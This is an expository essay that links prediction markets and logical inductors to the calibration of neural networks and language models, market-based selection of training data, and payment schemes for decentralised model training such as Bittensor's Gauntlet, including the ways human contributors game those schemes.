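If a single trader's orders are known in advance, prices that prevent it from profiting are easy to set. A rule can update each sentence's price by adding the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, then cutting off the result at 0 and 1. This rule is continuous because the trader's orders change continuously with prices, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences priced at 1 and sells only sentences priced at 0, so it cannot profit. For example, the unchanged price is 0.7 for a trader that wants to buy 0.7 − *p* shares at price *p*, and 1 for a trader that always wants one share.

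A computer can find a good enough approximation by searching through fractions. The algorithm accepts prices at which the trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ on day *n*, which limits the total gain over all days to less than 1.

To protect against every efficient trader, Garrabrant and colleagues combine them into one:

1. List all pairs of a program and a time limit. If a program exceeds its limit, it makes no trade that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list.
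2. For each program and each budget *b* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, scale down the program's trades so that it can never lose more than *b*.
3. Give program *k* with budget *b* a weight of $2^{-k-b}$, and add up the weighted orders. On day *n*, include only the first *n* programs.
4. Set the day's prices against this combined trader, the trading firm.

The firm can never lose more than $\sum_{k,b} 2^{-k-b}\,b = 2$. If some program exploited the market, one of its budgeted versions would too, and the firm would receive a fixed fraction of that version's unlimited gain. But the prices keep the firm's total gain below 1, so no program can exploit the market.

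The protection is weak in practice. Program 3 with a budget of 5 has a weight of 1/256. If it gained 768, the firm would gain at least 768/256 − 2 = 1, which is impossible, so the program must gain less than 768. For program 100 with the same budget, the limit is about $10^{32}$. The budgets here only limit losses and, unlike Kelly wealth, do not grow or shrink a trader's influence.

### What follows from the criterion

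Many properties of a logical inductor are proved by showing that if the property failed, some efficient trader would profit. Convergence is the simplest example. Suppose the price of a sentence fell below 0.4 and rose above 0.6 infinitely often. A trader could buy one share when the price was low, sell it when the price was high, and repeat. To keep its orders continuous, it could phase in its purchases as the price fell from 0.45 to 0.4 and its sales as the price rose from 0.55 to 0.6. Each cycle would still earn at least 0.1. The trader would never hold more than one share, so it could never be down by more than 0.45. This trader would exploit the market, so in a logical inductor every price must converge.

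The limit on holdings is essential. A trader who bought 10 shares in one cycle, 100 in the next and 1,000 in the one after would make money every time, but would not count as exploiting the market because they would also risk more and more.

Logical inductors can also recognise patterns before anyone has proved them. If an efficient program generates a sequence of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches 1 as *n* grows, even if the proofs are so long that the theorem prover will not reach them for centuries. Otherwise, for some fixed ε > 0, a trader could buy shares in these theorems whenever they were priced below 1 − ε, wait for the proofs, collect the profit and repeat.

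Calibration is another consequence. Among sentences with prices near 0.8, the fraction that are true approaches 0.8, provided that this fraction converges. It can instead swing back and forth forever, for example if the sentences come in blocks that are all true or all false, and each block is ten times as large as the one before.

None of these results gives a time by which it must hold. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function gives the time a logical inductor will take to price a given theorem close to 1, because such a function would let us decide which sentences are provable. They call the algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical.

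### A version for decisions

An agent that acts needs more than good forecasts, partly because it never learns what rewards its other options would have given. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) models an agent that faces a new set of options in each round, chooses one, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. Hypotheses take the place of traders, and each is an efficient program that recommends an option and estimates its reward.

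The agent must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose each round offers a choice between a sure payment *x*, which varies, and a payment equal to a remote binary digit of π. If no efficient program can predict the digits, choosing the digit pays 1/2 on average. The hypothesis "take the sure payment and expect *x*" is always right, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least *x*. Hypotheses of the form "take the digit and expect slightly less than 1/2" also do well in tests, so the estimates must approach at least 1/2. The estimates cannot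 exceed the rewards on average, so the agent has to earn the larger of the two amounts. To do that, it must take the digit when *x* is below 1/2 and the sure payment when *x* is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

The criterion also gives an answer where standard decision theory contradicts itself. For example, one option might pay 1/2 for certain, while the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure payment and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew its own choice would always prefer the option it had not chosen. An agent that meets the criterion of Oesterheld and colleagues learns to take the 1/2, because the hypothesis that recommends this never overestimates the reward. The theory covers only the reward in the current round, not a choice's effect on later rounds.

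### Gradient training offers no such guarantee

Ordinary training has no list of rival strategies and no budgets. The only orders come from training examples, and the model's predictions change after each order instead of accounting for it in advance. No theorem shows that a network trained this way resists every efficient betting strategy.

A finished network also cannot adjust its probabilities when a trader keeps winning. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.7 to a recognisable kind of event that occurs 60 per cent of the time. Someone who bets against these events in small enough amounts can expect to keep profiting as long as new cases arrive. Almost any fixed model has some error of this sort, so it is more useful to measure how much profit per example a limited class of strategies can make than to ask whether any profit is possible.

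For a trained model, such a strategy amounts to a correction, a simple rule that changes the model's predictions. Its profit is the fall in loss, as in Hanson's market. This suggests a practical test:

1. Choose a class of cheap corrections before looking at the results.
2. Find the best correction on one part of the held-out data.
3. Measure the fall in loss on another part.

The last step needs fresh data because the best of many corrections usually lowers the loss on the data used to choose it, even if the model has no real flaw. Boosting applies a similar test during training when it stops because no available classifier has a profitable trade.

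In the example, correcting 0.7 to 0.6 lowers the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.24 and the cross-entropy by 0.023.

### Calibration as the absence of profitable corrections

The simplest corrections depend only on the model's prediction. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind lowers its expected loss. For example, changing a prediction of 0.7 to 0.6 lowers the expected loss if events with that prediction occur 60 per cent of the time, but 0.7 is already the best single number if they occur 70 per cent of the time.

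Real models are at best nearly calibrated, so the test needs a measure of distance. For a prediction *f*(*x*) and an outcome *y* of 0 or 1, the smooth calibration error is

$$\mathrm{smCE} = \sup_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[(y-f(x))\,\eta(f(x))\right].$$

The function η takes values between −1 and 1 and changes no faster than the prediction does. The expression is the expected profit of a trader who sees only the price *f*(*x*), buys η shares at that price and pays nothing for moving the price, although Błasiok and colleagues do not describe it this way. The limit on how fast η changes resembles the continuity requirement for traders in a logical inductor.

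Let *G* be the largest fall in expected squared loss from replacing *f* with *f* + η, where η again changes no faster than *f*. Then

$$\mathrm{smCE}^2 \le G \le 2\,\mathrm{smCE}.$$

The proof is short. A correction η lowers the squared loss by

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[(y-f)\,\eta] - \mathbb{E}[\eta^2].$$

This is twice what the trader would earn after paying a quadratic fee for moving the price. Leaving out the fee gives the upper bound. If a trader's profit without the fee is β, multiplying the order by β reduces the loss by at least 2β² − β² = β², which gives the lower bound. If a corrected prediction would lie outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it back to the boundary does not increase the loss. If a model always predicts 0.7 for events that occur 60 per cent of the time, the smooth calibration error is 0.1 and *G* is 0.01, so the lower bound is exact.

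For cross-entropy, the corrections change the logit instead of the probability. Since logits act as LMSR shares, the largest possible fall in loss equals the best trader's average profit. Błasiok and colleagues allow corrections of up to 4 and prove that this profit is at least twice the square of the smooth calibration error. If no such trader can make more than 0.02 per example on a model, its smooth calibration error is therefore at most 0.1.

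A model trained to minimise a good loss can still be exploited. For example, logistic regression fails on a dataset in which half the examples are negative, with inputs spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are positive, with inputs spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of a positive label is 0 below −1, exactly 1/2 from −1 to 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, which is too high in one half of the middle region and too low in the other. Online gradient descent guarantees low regret here only relative to other S-shaped curves, so a trader whose predictions don't follow such a curve can still profit.

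A deep network can often represent the correction with an extra layer or two. Błasiok and colleagues therefore suggest that if a simple correction would noticeably improve a state-of-the-art network, further training would probably have found it. They prove a version of this for an idealised learner that minimises squared loss plus λ times a measure of complexity. If the learner can add any permitted correction to its model, and each adds at most 1 to the complexity, then *G* is at most λ and the calibration error is at most √λ. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) also uses the gap for logit corrections to study training with a squared penalty.

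It is a conjecture that stochastic gradient descent behaves like the idealised learner. It must also lower the loss on new data, since a network can leave no profit to be made on its training set and still be badly calibrated elsewhere. This may be why earlier image classifiers, trained to fit small datasets almost perfectly, were overconfident.

A trader who sees the input as well as the price can detect more errors. Suppose a model predicts 0.7 for everyone in two equally large groups, and the event occurs for 90 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other. The model is perfectly calibrated overall, yet a correction that uses group membership lowers the cross-entropy by 0.10 per example. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in some large collection. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2024) proves,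 roughly, that if small networks can represent a set of corrections, then minimising loss over slightly larger networks leaves none of those corrections profitable. The theorem applies to networks that minimise the loss, which gradient descent may not find.

### Calibration in language models

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to whole answers. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so they sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning. They took the model's confidence to be the share of responses in the largest group. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for example, its largest group is right on 70 per cent of the questions where its confidence is 70 per cent.

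They prove that this holds exactly when no correction of the following kind is profitable. The correction multiplies the probability of every answer in the largest group by the same factor $e^{\tau}$, where τ depends only on the model's confidence, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. In an LMSR on complete answers, this correction would be a purchase of τ shares of each answer in the group, though the paper does not mention markets.

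A language model writes one token at a time, so it could learn such a correction only if it could tell, before it started writing, how likely it was to give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that base models, which are trained only to predict text, would be well calibrated when they answer directly. They did not expect good calibration after reinforcement learning or other training that replaces cross-entropy with a different objective, or when a model reasons step by step before answering.

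The results of more than 650 experiments largely agreed. The experiments used models with 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters and four sets of trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whatever their size, while many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident. Three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model give a cleaner comparison. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example responses with cross-entropy were both better calibrated than a third version, which was fine-tuned in the same way and then trained on human preferences with a different loss.

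Base models that reasoned step by step on mathematics problems were underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often appeared in far less than 100 per cent of samples. A trader could profit by buying that answer. So a model can be easy to exploit and still give very accurate answers. Making it answer directly might remove the profit but lead to more mistakes.

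The experiments are good evidence for the predicted pattern, but the explanation is only partly proved. The equivalence between calibration and unprofitable corrections is a theorem, but the explanation also assumes that training removes every correction a model could easily learn. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this assumption indirectly by training small add-ons to predict, from a question alone, how a model's own answers would be distributed. The models whose answer distributions the add-ons predicted well were also better calibrated.

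### Arbitrage against a language model's forecasts

Calibration tests require known outcomes. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, avoid this requirement by looking for bets that make money whatever happens. They ask a model several logically related questions and treat its answers as the prices of separate logarithmic markets with *b* = 1. The model's score is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee in these markets.

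Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 60 per cent chance of winning an election that exactly one of them must win. A trader moves both prices to 0.5. Whichever party wins, the trader loses ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 on the winner's market and gains ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22 on the loser's, a sure profit of 0.04. In general, if the model gives probabilities *a* and *b* to an event and its negation, the guaranteed profit is

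$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\right),$$

which is zero only when *a* + *b* = 1. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is about what probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 would allow.

"Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" applied ten checks to eight language models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, using questions from forecasting websites and news articles. It also measured each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and the outcomes. In the table, a positive correlation means that forecasters that allowed larger arbitrage profits tended to be less accurate.

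| Check | o1-mini's failures, website questions | o1-mini's failures, news questions | Correlation with Brier score, website questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of one question | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Two events and both together | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event, a second event given the first, and both together | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
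| All ten checks combined | – | – | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The failure rates describe models that are now two years old. The correlations are of more lasting interest, but they come from a small set of forecasters, and stronger models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting. Error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on website questions and 0.38 on news questions. The combined arbitrage score correlated only slightly more strongly. The check on conditional probabilities correlated much more strongly, but it was chosen as the best of ten checks after the results were known, so it may be less reliable than it looks.

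Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by replacing them with the trader's consistent prices. The new forecasts did better on the checks used to correct them, but they weren't reliably more accurate or better on other checks. A forecaster can easily be consistent without knowledge. For example, one who gives every question a probability of 0.5 passes the checks on negation and rewording.

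On a set of questions of which 20 per cent come true, that forecaster would fail a calibration test. One who always answered 0.2 would pass, but would also give each negation 0.2, which allows a sure profit of 0.45. A third forecaster who gave every question 0.2 and every negation 0.8 would pass both tests, but would not know which events were more likely than others and would lose money to anyone who did.

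## Using the scores to choose data or pay contributors

Researchers can use profit scores to choose training data or to pay the people who improve a model. Payment is the harder test of the scores because people change what they submit once their pay depends on the scores.

### A market over training examples

Dropping the texts that In-Run Data Shapley scored as unprofitable sped up GPT-2's training, but computing the scores took a full training run. *Market-Driven Subset Selection for Budgeted Training* (Jha, Leplat and Phan, 2025) instead prices examples before training starts. Each example is a security in an LMSR, and the traders are signals of its usefulness, such as how poorly an existing model predicts the example's answer and how unusual the example is. Each signal buys shares in proportion to its standardised score for the example, and all signals have equal weight. The selection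 rule divides each price by the example's length raised to a power γ, then takes the highest-ranked examples until they fill a token budget.

Within one topic, taking logarithms shows that this ranks examples by

$$\frac{q_i}{b} - \gamma\ln \ell_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the number of shares, *b* the liquidity and $\ell_i$ the length in tokens. This is a weighted sum of the signals with a penalty for length, although Jha and colleagues present the market as an alternative to ad hoc weighted sums. They use *b* = 2 and γ = 1.6, so an example twice as long as another needs an average signal 2.2 standard deviations higher to rank equally. The securities also never pay out, which means that a misleading signal loses no money and keeps its influence.

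Fine-tuning a model on up to 60,000 tokens selected by the market from GSM8K, a set of 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems, gave 2.5 per cent accuracy. Selecting by the model's uncertainty alone gave 2.0 per cent. Both figures are averages of three runs with standard deviations of about one percentage point, so the difference means little. On AGNews, a set of news articles in four categories, the market did better than the best single signal. Training on 5 per cent of the articles gave 91.8 per cent accuracy with the market's selection, 92.1 per cent when it included a minimum number from each category, and 90.7 per cent with the best single signal. With 25 per cent of the articles, the market's selection gave 94.0 per cent and the best single signal gave 93.4 per cent. Neither experiment includes a randomly chosen subset for comparison, so neither shows whether selection helped at all.

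The abstract also states that the market reduced variation between runs on GSM8K, but in the results the standard deviation in loss was 0.016 for the market and 0.007 for uncertainty alone. *Prediction Markets are Learning Algorithms*, an essay by Zang and Andrade for Gensyn, repeats the claim of lower variance. Gensyn is a company with a commercial interest in decentralised training.

### Reweighting whole domains

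Choosing among domains, such as web pages, books and code, is easier than choosing among single examples because there are far fewer domains. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential method that first trains a small reference model on an ordinary mixture. It then trains a second small model, the proxy, while adjusting the domain weights. At each step, the algorithm measures how far the proxy's loss in domain *i* exceeds the reference model's, counting negative differences as zero, and multiplies the domain's weight by $e^{\eta\lambda_i}$, where $\lambda_i$ is that excess and $\eta$ is a step size. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and mixes in a small uniform share. The average weights over the run become the mixture for a larger model.

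With η = 1, two equally weighted domains with excess losses of 0.5 and 0.2 would move to 57 and 43 per cent. Apart from the uniform share, the weights are LMSR prices with each domain's total excess loss as its share count, though Xie and colleagues do not describe them this way. As in AdaBoost, weight moves to whatever the model does badly. Excess loss differs from profit because it measures how far the proxy lags behind in a domain, which could be high even if training on that domain did nothing for the others.

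Xie and colleagues used small proxy models, with 280 million parameters, to choose how much weight to give each domain in the training data of a model with 8 billion. On the Pile, the large model reached the baseline's accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000, and its final accuracy was 6.5 percentage points higher. Choosing the weights took 8 per cent as much computation as training the large model. The share of one collection of web pages rose from 11 to 61 per cent and that of arXiv papers fell from 11 to 0.4 per cent, yet loss decreased in every domain. The effect was smaller on a dataset with only eight domains. Using a proxy with a billion parameters shifted weight to a different collection of web pages, so the weights depend partly on the choice of proxy.

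Later comparisons were less favourable. *Aioli* (Chen, 2024) found that no existing method consistently beat stratified sampling, a simple fixed mixture. Some were up to 6.9 points worse in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. In *Chameleon* (2025), a 1.2-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 6.30 on arXiv papers with uniform sampling and 7.09 with DoReMi's weights, though this is a single domain whose weight DoReMi had cut sharply on the Pile. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) suggests a reason for such failures. It found that the ranking of domains at a small data scale reversed with ten times as much data.

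Online mixing needs no proxy because it changes the mixture weights during the main run. *DataFlex* (2026) describes one version for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It keeps the original mixture for 2,000 steps, then updates it using Exp3, a relative of Weighted Majority for learners that see only the results of the options they try. *TiKMiX* (2025) adjusts the mixture using estimates of each domain's influence on the current model, a measure closer to profit. Chen's own online method beat stratified sampling on all six datasets, but by only 0.27 perplexity points on average.

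Most evidence from larger models concerns data chosen before training. *UniGeM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method made training twice as data-efficient as random selection for models with 8 and 16 billion parameters. The method combines domain weights with filtering of individual examples, so the result does not show how much the weights contributed. It is still unknown whether online mixing keeps its small advantage in the largest models.

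### Paying for a lower test loss

In Abernethy and Frongillo's contest, which pays for the fall in test loss, a participant who changes the hypothesis from *w* to *w′* first pays a deposit. After the organiser reveals the test data *X*, the participant receives

$$\text{deposit} + L(w;X) - L(w';X).$$

The deposit must cover the largest possible loss on the bet. In the linear regression example, it is proportional to the distance between *w* and *w′*. If a move of 0.1 requires a deposit of 0.20 and the test loss falls by 0.03, the participant gets back 0.23. If the test loss rises by 0.03, the participant gets back 0.17. As in Hanson's market, the participant cannot change the first loss, so they expect the most profit from the change they think will lower the test loss most.

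An organiser can also scale all profits by a factor α. If a unit of loss costs a company a dollar and α is 0.2, the company pays $2 for an improvement worth $10. If the crowd makes the hypothesis $10 worse, participants forfeit $2, which partly offsets the company's loss. Abernethy and Frongillo suggest giving early participants vouchers, which the organiser must fund, to attract people who are reluctant to risk money.

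### Paying for gradients

Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own token for AI work, has made payments like these. According to *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), its tokens had a total market value of about $2.12 billion, so most insiders who report on its successes have a financial interest in the network.

In the early proposal, *BitTensor* (Steeves, Shaabana and McAteer, 2020), participants' models used one another's outputs. Each participant scored the others by estimating how much its own loss would rise without them, which is a removal value. Scores counted in proportion to the scorer's stake, meaning the tokens it held, and participants with high scores earned more stake. Stake therefore resembled a Kelly trader's wealth, except that participants earned it from one another's scores rather than from profit.

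Steeves and colleagues tested the idea only in simulation. When token rewards were large compared with the benefit of better predictions, every participant gave its whole score to itself, and all ended up with the same rank. Smaller rewards produced rankings that correlated with the ideal one. But Steeves and colleagues acknowledge that participants with high ranks would have a reason to oppose a cut in rewards.

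A later Bittensor contest produced language models with 700 million to 14 billion parameters. According to *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025), each contestant trained a whole model alone and the winner took the entire reward, which encouraged people to hoard their models. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues work for Macrocosmos, the company that developed the replacement described in their paper.

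Gauntlet, the system in Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, comes closest to paying for profit. In each round, participants train on their own computers and submit a compressed update Δ to a shared model. A validator, which acts as the scorer, tries an update on a random batch *D* of training data and calculates

$$L(\theta_t; D) - L(\theta_t - \beta\Delta; D),$$

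where β is smaller than the actual learning rate because a single update is noisier than an average of many. This is the fall in loss from a single trade. However, the scores varied so much from round to round that Gauntlet does not pay them out directly. It uses them to rank five participants at a time and keeps a running rating of each one, much as chess federations rate players. Payments therefore depend on relative performance, and they no longer add up to the fall in loss.

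The first large run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds, combining the updates from the 15 best-rated participants in each round. The model scored 51.0 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, the same as a centrally trained model, and was within half a point of that model on two other tests. The centrally trained model used 120 billion tokens, while the paid participants used between 100 and 200 billion, so the comparison is weak evidence about efficiency.

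*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) scaled the system up to 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 participants contributed. On average, 24.4 were active in a round, and the model used updates from 16.9 of them. The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. On HellaSwag it scored lower than Llama, 80.6 against 84.3. Clark (2026), in the outside newsletter *ImportAI 449*, likens it to a standard model from 2023 or 2024.

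Both Gauntlet papers were written mostly by people who work for organisations that build on Bittensor. Their published benchmark scores are good evidence that strangers can train a large model together over the internet. The evidence for the payment rule is weaker, because neither paper compares it with another rule on the same network.

### Copied and split submissions

Gauntlet tests all the updates in a round against the same starting model, so an exact copy of a good update would get the same score as the original. In Abernethy and Frongillo's contest, a copy would earn nothing, because the public hypothesis would already include the improvement.

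To discourage copying, the validator assigns each participant different training data and checks whether the participant's update lowers the loss more on those data than on a random batch. It scores each pass as +1 and each fail as −1, and multiplies the participant's rating by the running average of these scores. An honest participant who passes 70 per cent of the checks has an average of 0.4, while a copier who passes half has an average of zero. The check requires extra loss calculations and can penalise honest participants whose updates generalise well.

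Someone with ten GPUs (the processors used for training) might also register as ten participants. Gauntlet discourages this by subtracting the lowest score from each participant's score and making payments proportional to the square of the result. If one combined update scores 10 after the subtraction and ten separate ones score 1 each, the single square is 100 and the ten squares add up to 10. But separate updates may each score more than a tenth as much as the combined one, since extra data often brings diminishing returns. Ten registrations pay better than one if each scores more than $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 32 per cent, of the combined score. The paper does not give this threshold. Squaring also gives a participant with twice the score four times the pay, which favours people with the most hardware.

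### Waiting for others to move

Paying for updates in sequence has a different weakness, which is that it can discourage people from going first. In the earlier model that multiplies two weights, *u* and *v*, both weights start at 0 and the target is 1. Whoever changes *u* to 1 earns nothing, because the product is still 0. Whoever then changes *v* to 1 is paid for the whole fall in loss, which is 0.5 if the loss is half the squared error. If two people each know one of the right values, both would rather wait for the other.

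*Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows that Abernethy and Frongillo's contest is strategically identical to a prediction market, so results about when traders reveal what they know apply to both. According to the summary in *Multistable Perception, False Consensus, and Information Complements* (2023), traders reveal information early if others know much the same thing, and delay if their information is worth more combined with someone else's.

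Gauntlet's rounds remove the advantage of going last within a round, but the updates to *u* and *v* would then both score zero, even though together they eliminate the loss. With Shapley values, each person would get 0.25. Calculating these values exactly for 15 updates requires testing 32,768 combinations. Shapley values also reward false identities. If two people submit the same improvement, each gets half the credit, but if one of them registers twice, that person gets two thirds.

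### Fitting the test

Contributors can also score well by learning the test's answers in advance. Schilbe's *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* describes a Bittensor contest for shopping agents in which entries with precomputed answers scored above 90 per cent without doing any shopping. Schilbe's company runs the contest, so this is an admission against its own interest.

Abernethy and Frongillo's remedy is to pay on a random subset of the test labels and keep the choice secret until the bets are in, so participants have to predict well on all the labels. The organiser must keep buying or collecting fresh labels, and a small sample makes payments noisy. If the profit on a single example has a standard deviation of 1 and the true average improvement is 0.01, the organiser needs 40,000 examples to bring the standard error down to half the improvement. Gauntlet draws new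 batches from a large training set, which is easy and makes memorising a particular test impractical, but it pays only for predicting text like that in the training set.

### Short-term gains

An update that lowers the loss immediately can leave the model in a worse position for later training. Lidin and colleagues suggest that some participants in the 1.2-billion-parameter run tuned their settings for immediate improvement. During the first half of training, the loss fell faster than in the centrally trained run, but the final test results were about the same. Short-term incentives would produce this pattern, although participants may instead have processed more data early on.

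Paying contributors for an update's effect on the final model would remove this incentive, but they would have to wait until training ended to be paid. Estimating these effects accurately, as MAGIC does, also takes more compute than the training run.

### Sabotage and dishonest scorers

Some participants may want to damage the model, and a single huge update could do so before their rating falls. Gauntlet therefore rescales updates so that none can dominate the average, though this also shrinks unusually large updates that are useful. *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) gives an algorithm with a stronger guarantee that adding users never makes performance much worse, even if most of them are malicious. This guarantee applies to the simpler problem of learning from expert advice and does not cover neural-network training.

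Validators respond to payments too. Bittensor rewards them for agreeing with the consensus, and Learn Bittensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* explains that a validator who copies the expected consensus can earn more than one who does the scoring. Keeping scores secret for a while makes copying less profitable, but participants then wait longer to see how validators scored them.

In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator with the most stake chose which updates the model would use, so contributors had to trust that validator. Covenant AI, the company behind the 72-billion-parameter model, has since left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that Covenant AI's founder alleges one of Bittensor's creators still controls the network.
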